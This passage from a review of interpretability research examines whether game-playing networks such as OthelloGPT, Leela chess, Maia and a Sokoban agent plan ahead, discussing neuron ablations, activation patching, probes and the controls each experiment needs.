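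The study suggests that this comes from the training target, which spreads probability evenly over the legal moves. If earlier neurons raise the probability of some moves too much, neurons at the end can lower it again. The study did not test this explanation, but planning would explain the result poorly, because a network that predicts random moves gains nothing from avoiding a legal one. A strong penalty in the final layer may therefore help adjust the probabilities, much as the late suppression neurons in GPT-2 do.

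Suppression can also enforce a rule of the game. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studied attention heads in a Sudoku network that lower the logits of digits already present in a particular row, column or box. The researchers replaced the output of three heads with its average over 1,280 puzzles. The logits for illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own area and fell slightly in a comparable area. The comparison makes this convincing, because general damage to the network should have affected both areas.

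### How much simple rules explain

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules in OthelloGPT. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation from the pieces on each square, the last move and the pieces that move flipped. Each tree applied at most four tests in a row, yet the trees accurately described almost half of the neurons in layer 5.

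The researchers then replaced whole groups of well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they used average activations instead. The same substitution would be a strong test of a supposed lookahead neuron. If the network plays the same way when a short rule about the current board supplies the activation, the neuron's contribution can be computed without considering later positions. The limit on the tree's length matters because an unlimited tree could store the results of a complete search.

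The ablations used two patterns for each square, one diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which could make a move there legal. Each ablation removed the neurons that matched one pattern. The test positions were those where that pattern made the move legal, and the controls were those where only the other pattern did. Across the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move's logit fell by an average of 1.85 in the test positions and 0.68 in the controls. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of test cases and 0.8% of control cases.

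The tenfold difference therefore comes from counting cases where the move lost nearly all its probability; the average effect on the logit differed by less than a factor of three. In more than 90% of cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so other components must also support it. The drop in the control positions suggests that some of the removed neurons are used for more than one pattern.

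The other neurons in layer 5 may not compute anything more sophisticated. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on random games of 6×6 Othello and replaced each MLP block with a transcoder, a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units, called features, tend to have clearer meanings than ordinary neurons. Decision trees predicted 58.1% of the features in the first layer with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the last layer.

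This network also trained only to predict legal moves in random games, which is a reason to doubt that the decline reflects a shift from simple rules to lookahead. Zhang attributes the decline to more complex combinations, such as checking several directions for pieces that a move would trap. For 13.1% of the transcoder features, neither a single tree nor a collection of 100 trees performed well. Zhang takes this to mean that the list of about 700 board properties lacked the right concepts. Failure to find a short rule is weak evidence of lookahead, because the researcher may have tested the wrong properties.

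Correctly predicting when a neuron fires isn't enough to establish what it does when it fires. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons that best matched the event "G2 was flipped". Two of them marked G2 as the opponent's, and the other two had different functions related to that square. A neuron that fires on a winning move may likewise have another function, such as the end-of-game detection described earlier.

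In a harder test, Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, identified neurons that seemed to detect when particular pieces needed flipping, then ablated every neuron except the relevant ones. The network no longer flipped pieces correctly. This is mild evidence against the idea that each rule has its own neuron, but removing so many neurons at once may also have disrupted the computations that supplied inputs to the remaining ones.

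### A fork detector that turned out to grade knight moves

The 2026 series on Maia 3 used a similar process to study an attention head. Its first conclusion was wrong, and a further control corrected it. The experiments used the smallest version of the network, with 5 million parameters and eight layers, set to imitate strong players. The test positions came from human games on Lichess. In each one, a knight could move to attack the king and queen at once, and the opponent could not immediately capture it.

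The first post applied the logit lens to 500 of these forks and recorded where each fork's logit first rose above 2.5. In about 92% of cases, this happened right after the attention block of layer 5. This could mean that the layer detects forks, but it might instead be where the network settles on its best move of any kind, or where it works out knight moves in general.

In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman tested these alternatives by measuring other moves and editing the boards. The second-best move in each position crossed the threshold at that point only 18% of the time, which counts against the first alternative. Litman then removed the queen, so the same knight move gave check but forked nothing, and separately moved the king, so the knight attacked only the queen.

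| Knight move | Share crossing the threshold after layer 5 attention |
|---|---|
| Attacks king and queen | about 92% |
| Attacks king only | about 70% |
| Attacks queen only | 32% |
| Attacks neither | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore came from the check. The queen attack added to it, and through most of the network the logit for a fork was close to the sum of the two separate effects. A network that treated the fork as a single pattern might have raised the logit by more than that sum.

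Litman next removed each of layer 5's eight heads in turn. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head changed it by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head. This was strong evidence that head 5 mattered for these forks, but every edited board still involved a knight move, so the controls could not show whether the head responded to forks or to knights.

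The third post supplied the missing comparison by testing 250 pawn forks. Removing the head made almost no difference to them, so the head was not a general fork detector. Further tests sorted knight moves by their quality and by what they attacked. In the table, a positive number means the head had been suppressing the move, and a "hollow" attack is one on a piece that is defended or not worth capturing.

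| Knight move | Average change in its logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Good, with a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good, without a new attack | −0.30 |
| Bad, with a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, without a new attack | +0.78 |
| Hollow attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Hollow attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Hollow attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Hollow attack on a pawn | −0.11 |

According to the post, these results mean that the head grades knight moves by threat. But the post defines a good move as the network's first choice and a bad move as one the network ranked low, and those rankings already include the head's contribution. Even a head that raised and lowered the scores of knight moves at random would appear to support good moves, because the moves it raised would more often rank first. Ratings from an independent chess engine would avoid this problem. The results for hollow attacks are less affected,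 because they compare moves by the piece attacked.

The head seems to respond to attacks that exist only after the knight has moved. A lookahead component must do this, but a static rule can do it too. Because a knight's jumps are fixed, a rule can check which enemy pieces are one jump away from the landing square without representing the position after the move. Part of the head's attention follows a learned template shaped like a knight's jumps, although the experiments did not isolate that template's effect. The evidence fits a static grading of knight moves at least as well as it fits lookahead.

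The skill setting also affects which components appear to matter. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* ablated every head at different settings and found that the heads with the most influence on knight forks lay deeper in the network as skill rose. The first post in the series had predicted that tactics would appear in earlier layers at higher skill. A deeper layer does not mean a later ply, so this result is little evidence of how far ahead the network looks. But an ablation at one skill setting may miss the heads that matter at another.

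### When an ablation misleads

Ablating a component may have no effect if other components take over. *Attention weight is not information flow* (2026) notes that removing a single head from a real language model often barely changes its behaviour, because other heads do the same work.

In a 6×6 Othello network, Zhang zeroed nine layer-4 features that represented an opponent's piece on a particular square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that piece rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, but zeroing an unrelated feature left it at 0.02%. Zeroing the corresponding features in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Either later layers rebuilt the missing information, or other features in the same layers also carried it.

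If a suspected neuron has backups, researchers can ablate the whole group at once, but a null result is informative only if they know the ablation works. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a check. The study looked for attention heads that suppress the move game theory prescribes when language models play strategic games. Removing the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past actions shifted the output measure by only 0.041.

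Removing all 32 heads in one layer shifted the same measure by 0.220, which confirmed that the method could detect an effect. Pushing the residual stream along a single direction produced a swing of about 0.6. The suppression was real, but those five heads did not account for it. A penalty on winning moves could also be spread across many components, and ranking components and removing the top few would then miss most of it.

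Removing part of a network can also improve its output without showing that the part exists to cause errors. At one point in a game, Zhang zeroed a layer-1 feature that responded to a mixture of past moves, pieces and flips. The total probability of legal moves rose from 75.1% to 91.4%, mostly because one illegal move became less likely. The feature was harmful in that position but may have been useful in others. If removing a neuron restores a winning move, researchers should check what the removal does in other positions before concluding that the neuron's function is to suppress winning moves.

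Results also depend on how the researcher measures an effect. In one OthelloGPT position, ablation cut a legal move's logit from 8.6 to 4.0, but the illegal moves' logits were still lower, at about 2.2, so the network's legal-move accuracy did not change. Counting changes in the top move can instead exaggerate a small effect, because a slight disturbance can reverse the order of two nearly tied moves.

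Cutting the lookahead link described earlier, in one of Leela's attention heads, displaced the correct move in 29.9% of positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that cutting a control, the most-attended other link in the same head, displaced it in 5.8%. The median probability of the correct move at that layer was only 39%. On a stricter measure, a fall of more than 1 in the move's log-odds, the figures were 14.7% and 1.4%, so the lookahead link's effect rose from about five times the control's to about ten times.

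A neuron found in one trained network may also have no counterpart in another. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected attention heads by what they responded to and then ablated them, using the same procedure in three language models of about a billion parameters on four tasks. Xu compared the results with ablations of matched random heads, repeated with ten random seeds. The procedure worked across the models, but the circuits it identified in one model did not carry over to the others. Researchers should therefore train several networks from different random starts and repeat the search in each before making a general claim about small game-playing transformers.

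## Testing whether future moves are represented and used

Ruling out short rules one by one makes lookahead more plausible, but the evidence is still indirect. A more direct test is to check whether the network holds information about a later move, and whether changing that information changes the move it makes now.

Probing or ablation alone can mislead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, Nagar and Tan found information that a model represented but did not use. They gave their best tic-tac-toe model boards that no legal game can reach, and probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer. The model still chose moves on them as it did on ordinary boards, since training had never rewarded it for flagging them. Ablation, in turn, can change the move without revealing what the removed activations contained.

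Jenner and colleagues looked for both parts in Leela. Leela computes each move's logit from the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so the researchers guessed that earlier layers also store later moves on the squares those moves involve. They fine-tuned the network to work from the current board alone, because the original also takes earlier boards as input, and editing a whole history would have been much harder. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

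### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides. Many have obvious solutions, so the researchers discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves.

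They also required Leela to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50%, because a network that fails a puzzle may be representing some other line, and nobody would know which one to look for. Finally, the small network had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, because the move at ply 3 usually depends on that reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

The filter removes puzzles that the small network's heuristics can solve. But Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it has room for many more heuristics, some of which could solve the puzzles that remain.

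Filtering also raised, from 47% to 83%, the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects below are stronger in these puzzles, so the averages describe forcing sacrifices better than they describe ordinary chess. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela uses lookahead in every position.

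### Patching one square at a time

In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The landing squares of plies 1 and 3 are therefore g6 and h4.

Activation patching needs a second position that is nearly identical but has a different best move. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but barely changed the small network's probability for it. It rejected edits that made the position much better for the player, often by offering something like a free queen. From the rest, it chose the edit that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The aim was to find edits that matter for reasons simple heuristics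 miss.

The researchers then ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the edited position, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell. For a move with probability $p$, the log odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

As expected, the edited square mattered most in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only there. The landing square of ply 1 mattered most in the late layers, also as expected, because Leela computes the move's logit there. In the middle layers, the landing square of ply 3 became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

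For comparison, the researchers took the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle. Its effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This control is demanding because it uses the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle. It rules out that patching just any square in the middle layers has a similar effect.

The result does not show what the activations on the ply-3 square contain. A static rule that recognises the knight sacrifice would also have to check whether a rook can reach h4, and might store the answer on h4.

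The landing square of ply 2, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, even when it differed from the landing square of ply 1. This seems odd if the network looks ahead, because lookahead has to take the opponent's reply into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. Minimax supports the second suggestion, because removing one of the opponent's replies can raise a move's value but never lower it.

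### One connection from ply 3 to ply 1

Information stored at the ply-3 square can affect the current move only if it reaches the squares from which Leela computes that move's logit. To find the route, the researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one that carries information from the ply-3 landing square to the ply-1 landing square. Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability of 50% to below about 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cut the same connection, from the ply-3 landing square to the ply-1 landing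 square, in forgotten puzzles.

The comparison rules out a general dependence on the head, and it shows which way the information flows. But the effect was below 1.5 in most puzzles, so the information must often take other routes or not matter much. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from ply 1, the result reversed, and cutting the other 4,095 weights did more damage than cutting the single weight. The head may have a different function in those positions.

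Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they appear but are inconsistent, and that some puzzles show none. Jenner considered this inconsistency one of the main reasons for scepticism. The researchers could explain the exceptions they examined by hand, but Jenner accepted that these explanations might not convince readers.

### Working out what follows ply 3

A network that looks ahead should also process the position that a later move would create. Some of Leela's attention heads have attention weights that follow how a particular type of piece moves. The researchers inspected examples and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360 heads. If Leela represents a rook move to h4, its rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that the rook would attack from there.

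To test this, the researchers blocked information from flowing out of the ply-3 landing square, but only in heads that matched the piece making that move. They kept the weight linking the square to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles with more than three plies, so that there was still something to work out after ply 3.

The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Making the same cut in the heads for the other two piece types had little effect, even though it always involved more heads. Cutting the flow from a random square also had little effect. The drop therefore depends on how the piece would move from a square it has not yet reached, rather than on the size of the intervention.

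A static rule could still produce this pattern if it selects squares a rook can reach and from which it would attack the king. Such a rule combines two rook moves geometrically, using only the current position. Piece-movement heads probably also have many simpler uses.

### Reading the later move with a probe

The patching experiments show that a square matters, and a probe can test whether it identifies the later move. Jenner and colleagues designed theirs to resemble the calculation in L12H12. Given the landing square of ply 1, $t_1$, it estimates the probability that ply 3 lands on square $y$:

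$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the residual-stream vector on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices the probe learns. The formula scores how well the vectors on the two squares match. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece starts from.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it predicted the ply-3 landing square correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random guess among the 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so even the random network preserves enough of the board for a probe to learn something. The gap between 15% and 92% shows how much easier training made it to read the later move from the network.

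This control does not establish that Leela represents the square as part of a later move. A trained network may mark squares from which an attack would be strong, and in a forced combination the ply-3 square is often the strongest. A stricter test would check whether the probe can distinguish the true ply-3 square from others where an attack looks equally strong but fails. The 92% also applies only to puzzles that have one clear line and that Leela solves.

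Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The researchers tried to connect the probe to the network's choices by subtracting the direction it found from the activations. This often harmed performance, but random changes did about as much harm. They also had no result in which adding a different future move made Leela switch to another first move.

The evidence that the later move is represented and the evidence that it is used come from separate experiments. The probe shows that the move at ply 3 can be decoded from a square's activations, and the interventions show that the activations on the same square affect the move at ply 1. No experiment changed only the identity of the later move while leaving the other information in that square's activations unchanged.

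### Looking beyond ply 3

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines in the same version of Leela. The paper reports information "up to seven moves ahead", which means ply 7, the player's own fourth move.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares the pieces land on. Each puzzle's label has one digit per ply, and a repeated digit means a repeated square. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, the opponent moves to the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves somewhere else. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares are different.

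The effects varied greatly between these groups. L12H12 was the most important head in the 112 group, while no single head mattered much in the 122 or 123 groups. L12H12 also had a larger effect when the line ended in checkmate. In longer puzzles, L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more when the line did not end in checkmate.

The same differences appeared at ply 5. Patching its landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate effect in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. The effect depends on the last three digits. It is largest when the opponent has just replied on the player's square (223) and smallest when the player's next move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved (233). The order is the same at ply 3 and roughly the same at ply 7. In some five-ply puzzles, L12H12 carried information directly from the ply-5 square to the ply-1 square.

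Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar mechanisms for future moves at different distances, which is evidence against Leela having memorised a separate set of tricks for each ply. But the mechanisms depend on a particular arrangement of captures, while a general search procedure should work for any arrangement. Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

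The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. In puzzles of type 1123456, the probe became less accurate for each later move by the player, and for ply 7 it did only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the ply-7 square had a small effect. Cruz suggests that ply 7 is near the limit of Leela's lookahead.

Play also weakens as the mate gets further away. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tested a newer and stronger Leela network without search. It solved 99.6% of puzzles with a mate in one, 89.0% with a mate in three and 70.7% with a mate in five, which ends at ply 9. The network still finds most of the longest mates, so either its lookahead reaches further or static rules compensate for its limits.

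The network represents the opponent's replies, but no experiment has shown that it uses them. Cruz's probes could read the replies at plies 2 and 4, though ply 4 was harder to read than ply 5, which comes later. Patching the squares of these replies had no clear effect.

### More than one line at a time

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line in each puzzle. To study alternative lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and each move led to a clear continuation. Cruz also required the two lines to have different landing squares at plies 1 and 3, and excluded checkmates. Only 609 puzzles met all these criteria.

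Patching the ply-3 square of either line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is expected if Leela looks ahead, since damaging one plan should favour the other.

The experiment suggests that Leela evaluates both lines, but it doesn't show that Leela compares them directly. Lowering one move's logit always raises the probability of the others, so two independent evaluations would be enough to produce the result. The effects were also smaller than in the single-line puzzles, and some groups contained only a few dozen positions.

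*Tracing the Thought* provides evidence for parallel evaluation. For the two most likely moves in each position, it identified the 100 features that most influenced each move. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, though random sets would have overlapped by 0.2%.

Jenner described to Filan an informal test that comes closer to showing whether Leela compares lines. In positions with two ways to begin a mating attack, damaging one left Leela's predicted chance of winning high. Damaging both reduced it by more than the sum of the separate effects. Minimax would behave like this, because a player needs only one winning move. The researchers tried the test on only a few puzzles and did not publish the results.

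### Changing a represented reply

*Tracing the Thought* also includes an intervention on the opponent's possible replies. In its main example, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7.

The researchers found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activation from g7 to h7 without changing the board, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network now treated h7 as a square where Black's rook could capture the queen.

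This result resembles what depth-2 lookahead predicts, but a static rule against putting the queen on a defended square would produce the same drop. The feature comes from the network's first layer and reflects lines along which the rook can already move.

The example also shows that the model can pass over an immediate win for a reason that has little to do with a later gain. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detected this pawn raised it to 90.6%. The researchers attribute the original choice to excessive concern with defence. The penalty on the mating move depended on a pawn on the current board, though this is only one position.

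### A similar criterion for language models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar two-part criterion for text in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature must promote a particular later word, and suppressing it early must change both the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. If the feature matters only just before that word appears, they call the process improvisation.

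Earlier research had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as it completed a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and when researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Nainani and colleagues gave the same task to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It also ended its line with "habit", but features for the word affected the output only at the last step. Because both models produced a rhyme, readers could not tell from the finished lines which one had planned.

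The researchers then examined 60 programming tasks that Gemma solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the others unclassified. In one task, the model wrote a comma and then an instruction to sort by the item at index 1. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

They also used a "can't say" category, which would be useful for board games. It covers cases where the later word already appears in the prompt, because the feature may be responding to the word there. The equivalent in a game is a threat that is already on the board. It also covers interventions that make the model produce nonsense, since these may have caused general damage.

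When an intervention improves the output, its effect is harder to dismiss as damage to the model. In one task, an earlier version of Gemma, without instruction training, had features for both the correct formula and a wrong one that contained a minus sign. Suppressing the minus sign features led the model to the correct formula. The equivalent in chess would be to suppress one represented future move and see Leela switch to another good plan. Cruz's experiments with two lines of play come close to this.

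The criterion can still produce false positives. Nainani and colleagues found features that passed both parts even though only one of the ten words they promoted most was relevant to the task.

### Patching a tic-tac-toe network

The method works only on a network with at least two layers, because the network needs one layer to store a result on one square and another to use it on a different square. Consider a one-layer transformer that has a token for each square and computes each move's logit from the final vector of the destination square. Before the attention block, the vector for an empty square encodes only that the square is empty. After the block, no more information passes between squares. Patching an empty ply-3 square therefore can't change the logit of a move to another square. The architecture guarantees this null result, whatever the network learned in training.

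Suppose a network has enough layers and plays well on these boards, where it is X's turn.

```
 Original           No threat at 3     No threat at 5

  X | 2 | 3          1 | 2 | 3          X | 2 | 3
 ---+---+---        ---+---+---        ---+---+---
  O | 5 | 6          O | 5 | X          O | 5 | X
 ---+---+---        ---+---+---        ---+---+---
  7 | X | O          7 | X | O          7 | 8 | O
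```

On the original board, used above to test neurons, X wins by playing 2, which creates threats at 3 and 5. On the middle board, one of X's marks has moved from 1 to 6, so playing 2 would create a threat only at 5. On the right-hand board, the other mark has moved from 8 to 6, so playing 2 would create a threat only at 3. On both changed boards, O can block the threat, and X no longer has a winning move.

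The researcher runs the network on the original board and copies in the activations of one square from an edited board, repeating this at every layer. The researcher then measures the logit of move 2 minus the logit of move 6, a legal move that doesn't win. If the network uses its later wins to choose 2, the effects of copying should depend on which edited board the activations come from.

| Square patched | Activations from the middle board | Activations from the right-hand board |
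|---|---|---|
| 3 | large drop | little change |
| 5 | little change | large drop |
| 7 (control) | little change | little change |

Square 7 is a suitable control because it is empty on all three boards and plays no part in the fork. The switch between the columns matters more than the size of either drop, because if patching square 3 lowers the score equally with both sets of activations, the square may be important in general. The edited squares and square 2 don't belong in the comparison because they should matter under any explanation.

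Every edit to such a small board changes several lines at once, so the researcher should average over many sets of boards. Activations from unrelated boards provide another control, as they did in Nagar and Tan's patching experiment.

If the network receives a list of moves instead of a board, the researcher has to use a probe to find a direction that represents the ply-3 move, then change the activations along that direction. This has to have a larger effect than random changes of the same size. The direction found by Leela's probe did not pass this test.

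### Connect Four and the result that would count against lookahead

Connect Four allows a cleaner test. The researcher can choose positions in which X makes a threat, O has to block it, and X then wins by playing directly on top of O's piece. X can't yet play in the space that wins at ply 3, because the space below it is still empty. The activations on that space therefore can't simply represent the value of a move X could make now, as the activations on square 3 might in tic-tac-toe.

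The researcher can make the edited position by swapping the colours of two pieces so that the final move no longer completes a line. This keeps the number of pieces the same and leaves none floating. A suitable control is the space above the next free one in another column, because that space is also unavailable at ply 1. A program that searches two plies can replace the weak chess network as a filter by removing the positions it solves.

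A null result counts against lookahead only if the patching method is shown to work. In a network with a token for each space, patching the edited space in early layers and the landing space of ply 1 in late layers should change the network's move, as it did in Leela. If those patches change the move but patching the ply-3 space has no more effect than patching the controls at any layer, the network probably does not store and use later moves in this form. It could still store them elsewhere, so the researcher should also patch groups of spaces and directions found with probes. Even an accurate probe for ply 3 would not show lookahead if changing the activations it reads never changed the network's move.

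For a suppressed win, the researcher should also measure the penalty itself. Suppose X holds 1 and 2 and O holds 5 and 9 on a tic-tac-toe board, so X can win immediately at 3, but a neuron in a late layer lowers that move's score. If the network is suppressing the move in favor of a slower win, it must use square 7, because both of X's possible forks involve it. The researcher can copy in the activations of square 7 from a board where O holds 4 and 5, which blocks the left column. If the neuron then fires less, the penalty may depend on information about the slower win. If it fires just as strongly, and the same kind of patch changes the network's choice on fork boards, the penalty has some other cause.

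## Comparing the network with small models whose planning has been traced

A neuron that suppresses winning moves is easier to judge when compared with a network whose planning researchers have traced through its weights. The most complete example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban is simpler than a board game in one respect, because it has no opponent and a plan is just a sequence of the player's own moves.

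### The Sokoban network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the network and trained it by reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It has about 1.3 million parameters and no built-in rules of the game or search program.

The network is recurrent: it keeps an internal state and updates it repeatedly with the same weights. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, making nine sequential steps of computation. The state then carries over to the next move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a map of the grid with one number per square. Small sets of weights called kernels update these maps. A kernel computes a square's new value from that square and its eight neighbours, so most information travels one square per update.

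The first evidence of planning was the network's behaviour, which a large collection of heuristics might also produce. Guez and colleagues reported that the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, did well on levels harder than those it had trained on, and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) proposed that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They used probes to predict, from the network's activations at each square, which way a box would next leave that square or from which side the player would next enter it. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to make the network take the long one. Edits to the last layer worked in 98.8% of attempts for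 the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route. Random edits of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult benchmark levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. But they found little sign that the network compared several plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search.

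### A map of future pushes

In a later study of the weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that they could read the plan without a probe. They classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves of the boxes or the player. For example, a high value at a square in a "box down" channel means that the player will push a box down from that square.

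The diagram shows an idealised case, where B is a box, T is the target, and the plan is to push the box down twice, then right twice.

```
 Level          "Down" channel     "Right" channel

 B  .  .         1  0  0            0  0  0
 .  .  .         1  0  0            0  0  0
 .  .  T         0  0  0            1  1  0
```

The network builds this plan forward from the box and backward from the target. Kernels that read the level first activate a few squares next to each, and plan extension kernels then lengthen these partial plans. Where the "down" channel is active, a forward kernel activates the square below, because the push would leave the box there. A backward kernel activates the square the box would have to come from. If a push to the right from the bottom middle square reaches the target, the kernel activates the bottom left square, because a push to the right from there would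 bring the box to the bottom middle.

Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so the plan tends to continue in a straight line until something blocks it.

These kernels encode how each push changes the position of a box, which is part of the rules of Sokoban. The network therefore learned a partial model of the game, although its training rewarded it only for placing boxes and finishing levels quickly.

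The researchers tested whether the path channels matter by erasing the values that certain channels had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current view of the level. This removes stored plans but leaves the channels working. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because erasing more channels could do more damage whichever channels they are, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

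They also edited the channels directly to make the player take a different action of their choosing. Across 10,000 moves, this worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels but only 53.2% with the player's own channels, because the player's channels affect the action only when the player is not pushing a box.

### Suppression between competing plans

In the level above, the player could also push the box right twice and then down twice. The network can begin to build both routes, but the player can push the box only one way at a time. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the channel with the highest activation shuts off the others.

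Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both directions started with similar activations at the box, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two channels to zero, both directions stayed active.

The network had therefore suppressed a push that would have solved the level just as well. Someone who measured only that drop would see a penalty on a good move and miss that the drop served to commit the network to one plan. A tic-tac-toe network could in principle suppress an immediate win for the same reason, if its training rewarded a fork as much as a win and the two moves competed.

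Inhibition between moves is not by itself evidence of planning, since scores from static rules could compete through the same weights. The inhibition in the Sokoban network is part of a planning process because the competing activations represent routes, and the researchers had identified the kernels that build those routes.

This also weakens the earlier conclusion that the network does not search. The network keeps fragments of several routes active at once and selects among them, which is close to comparing continuations by a general procedure. However, it compares the strength of activations, which does not closely match how good a route is.

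The network usually prefers short routes because they connect first, and it does not appear to count the pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 pushes and one of 7. When each route lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. So even a network that plans may reject the better move.

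### Negative signals that travel back from a wall

The Sokoban network also suppresses moves because of what would happen later. In one large level, it built a route backward from the target and reached a junction where the route could continue straight or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so the route continued straight, turned at a wall and ran into another wall.

Walls produce negative activations in the path channels. The extension kernels that had lengthened the route carried these negative values back along it, one square at a time. This weakened the activation at the junction until the network switched to the other branch, which led to the solution.

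The researchers tested this by making the negative values at the last wall positive. The negative signal no longer travelled back, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square's activation had more than halved next to a square with a negative value. In the channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead, the change prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases.

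In the channels for nearer moves, it prevented the drop in only 48.9% of cases. The researchers suggest that negative values there often come from competition between directions or from rules that keep a box from getting stuck. The network can therefore lower a move's activation for several reasons, and a negative value alone does not show which one applies.

The signal starts from the wall, which is already on the current board. A static rule could also penalize a push that runs directly into a wall, but a short one could not easily penalize a push several squares away for starting a route that eventually fails. In the Sokoban network, the penalty reaches the earlier push only through the moves the network represents in between.

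For a suppressed win in a board game, the patching test on the slower win described earlier is the equivalent of the wall experiment. The researcher should also look for an equivalent of the extension kernels, which would be weights that compute the position a possible move at ply 1 would lead to. If the network has no such weights and a suppression neuron's only input is the current marks, the neuron can't be responding to a later position.

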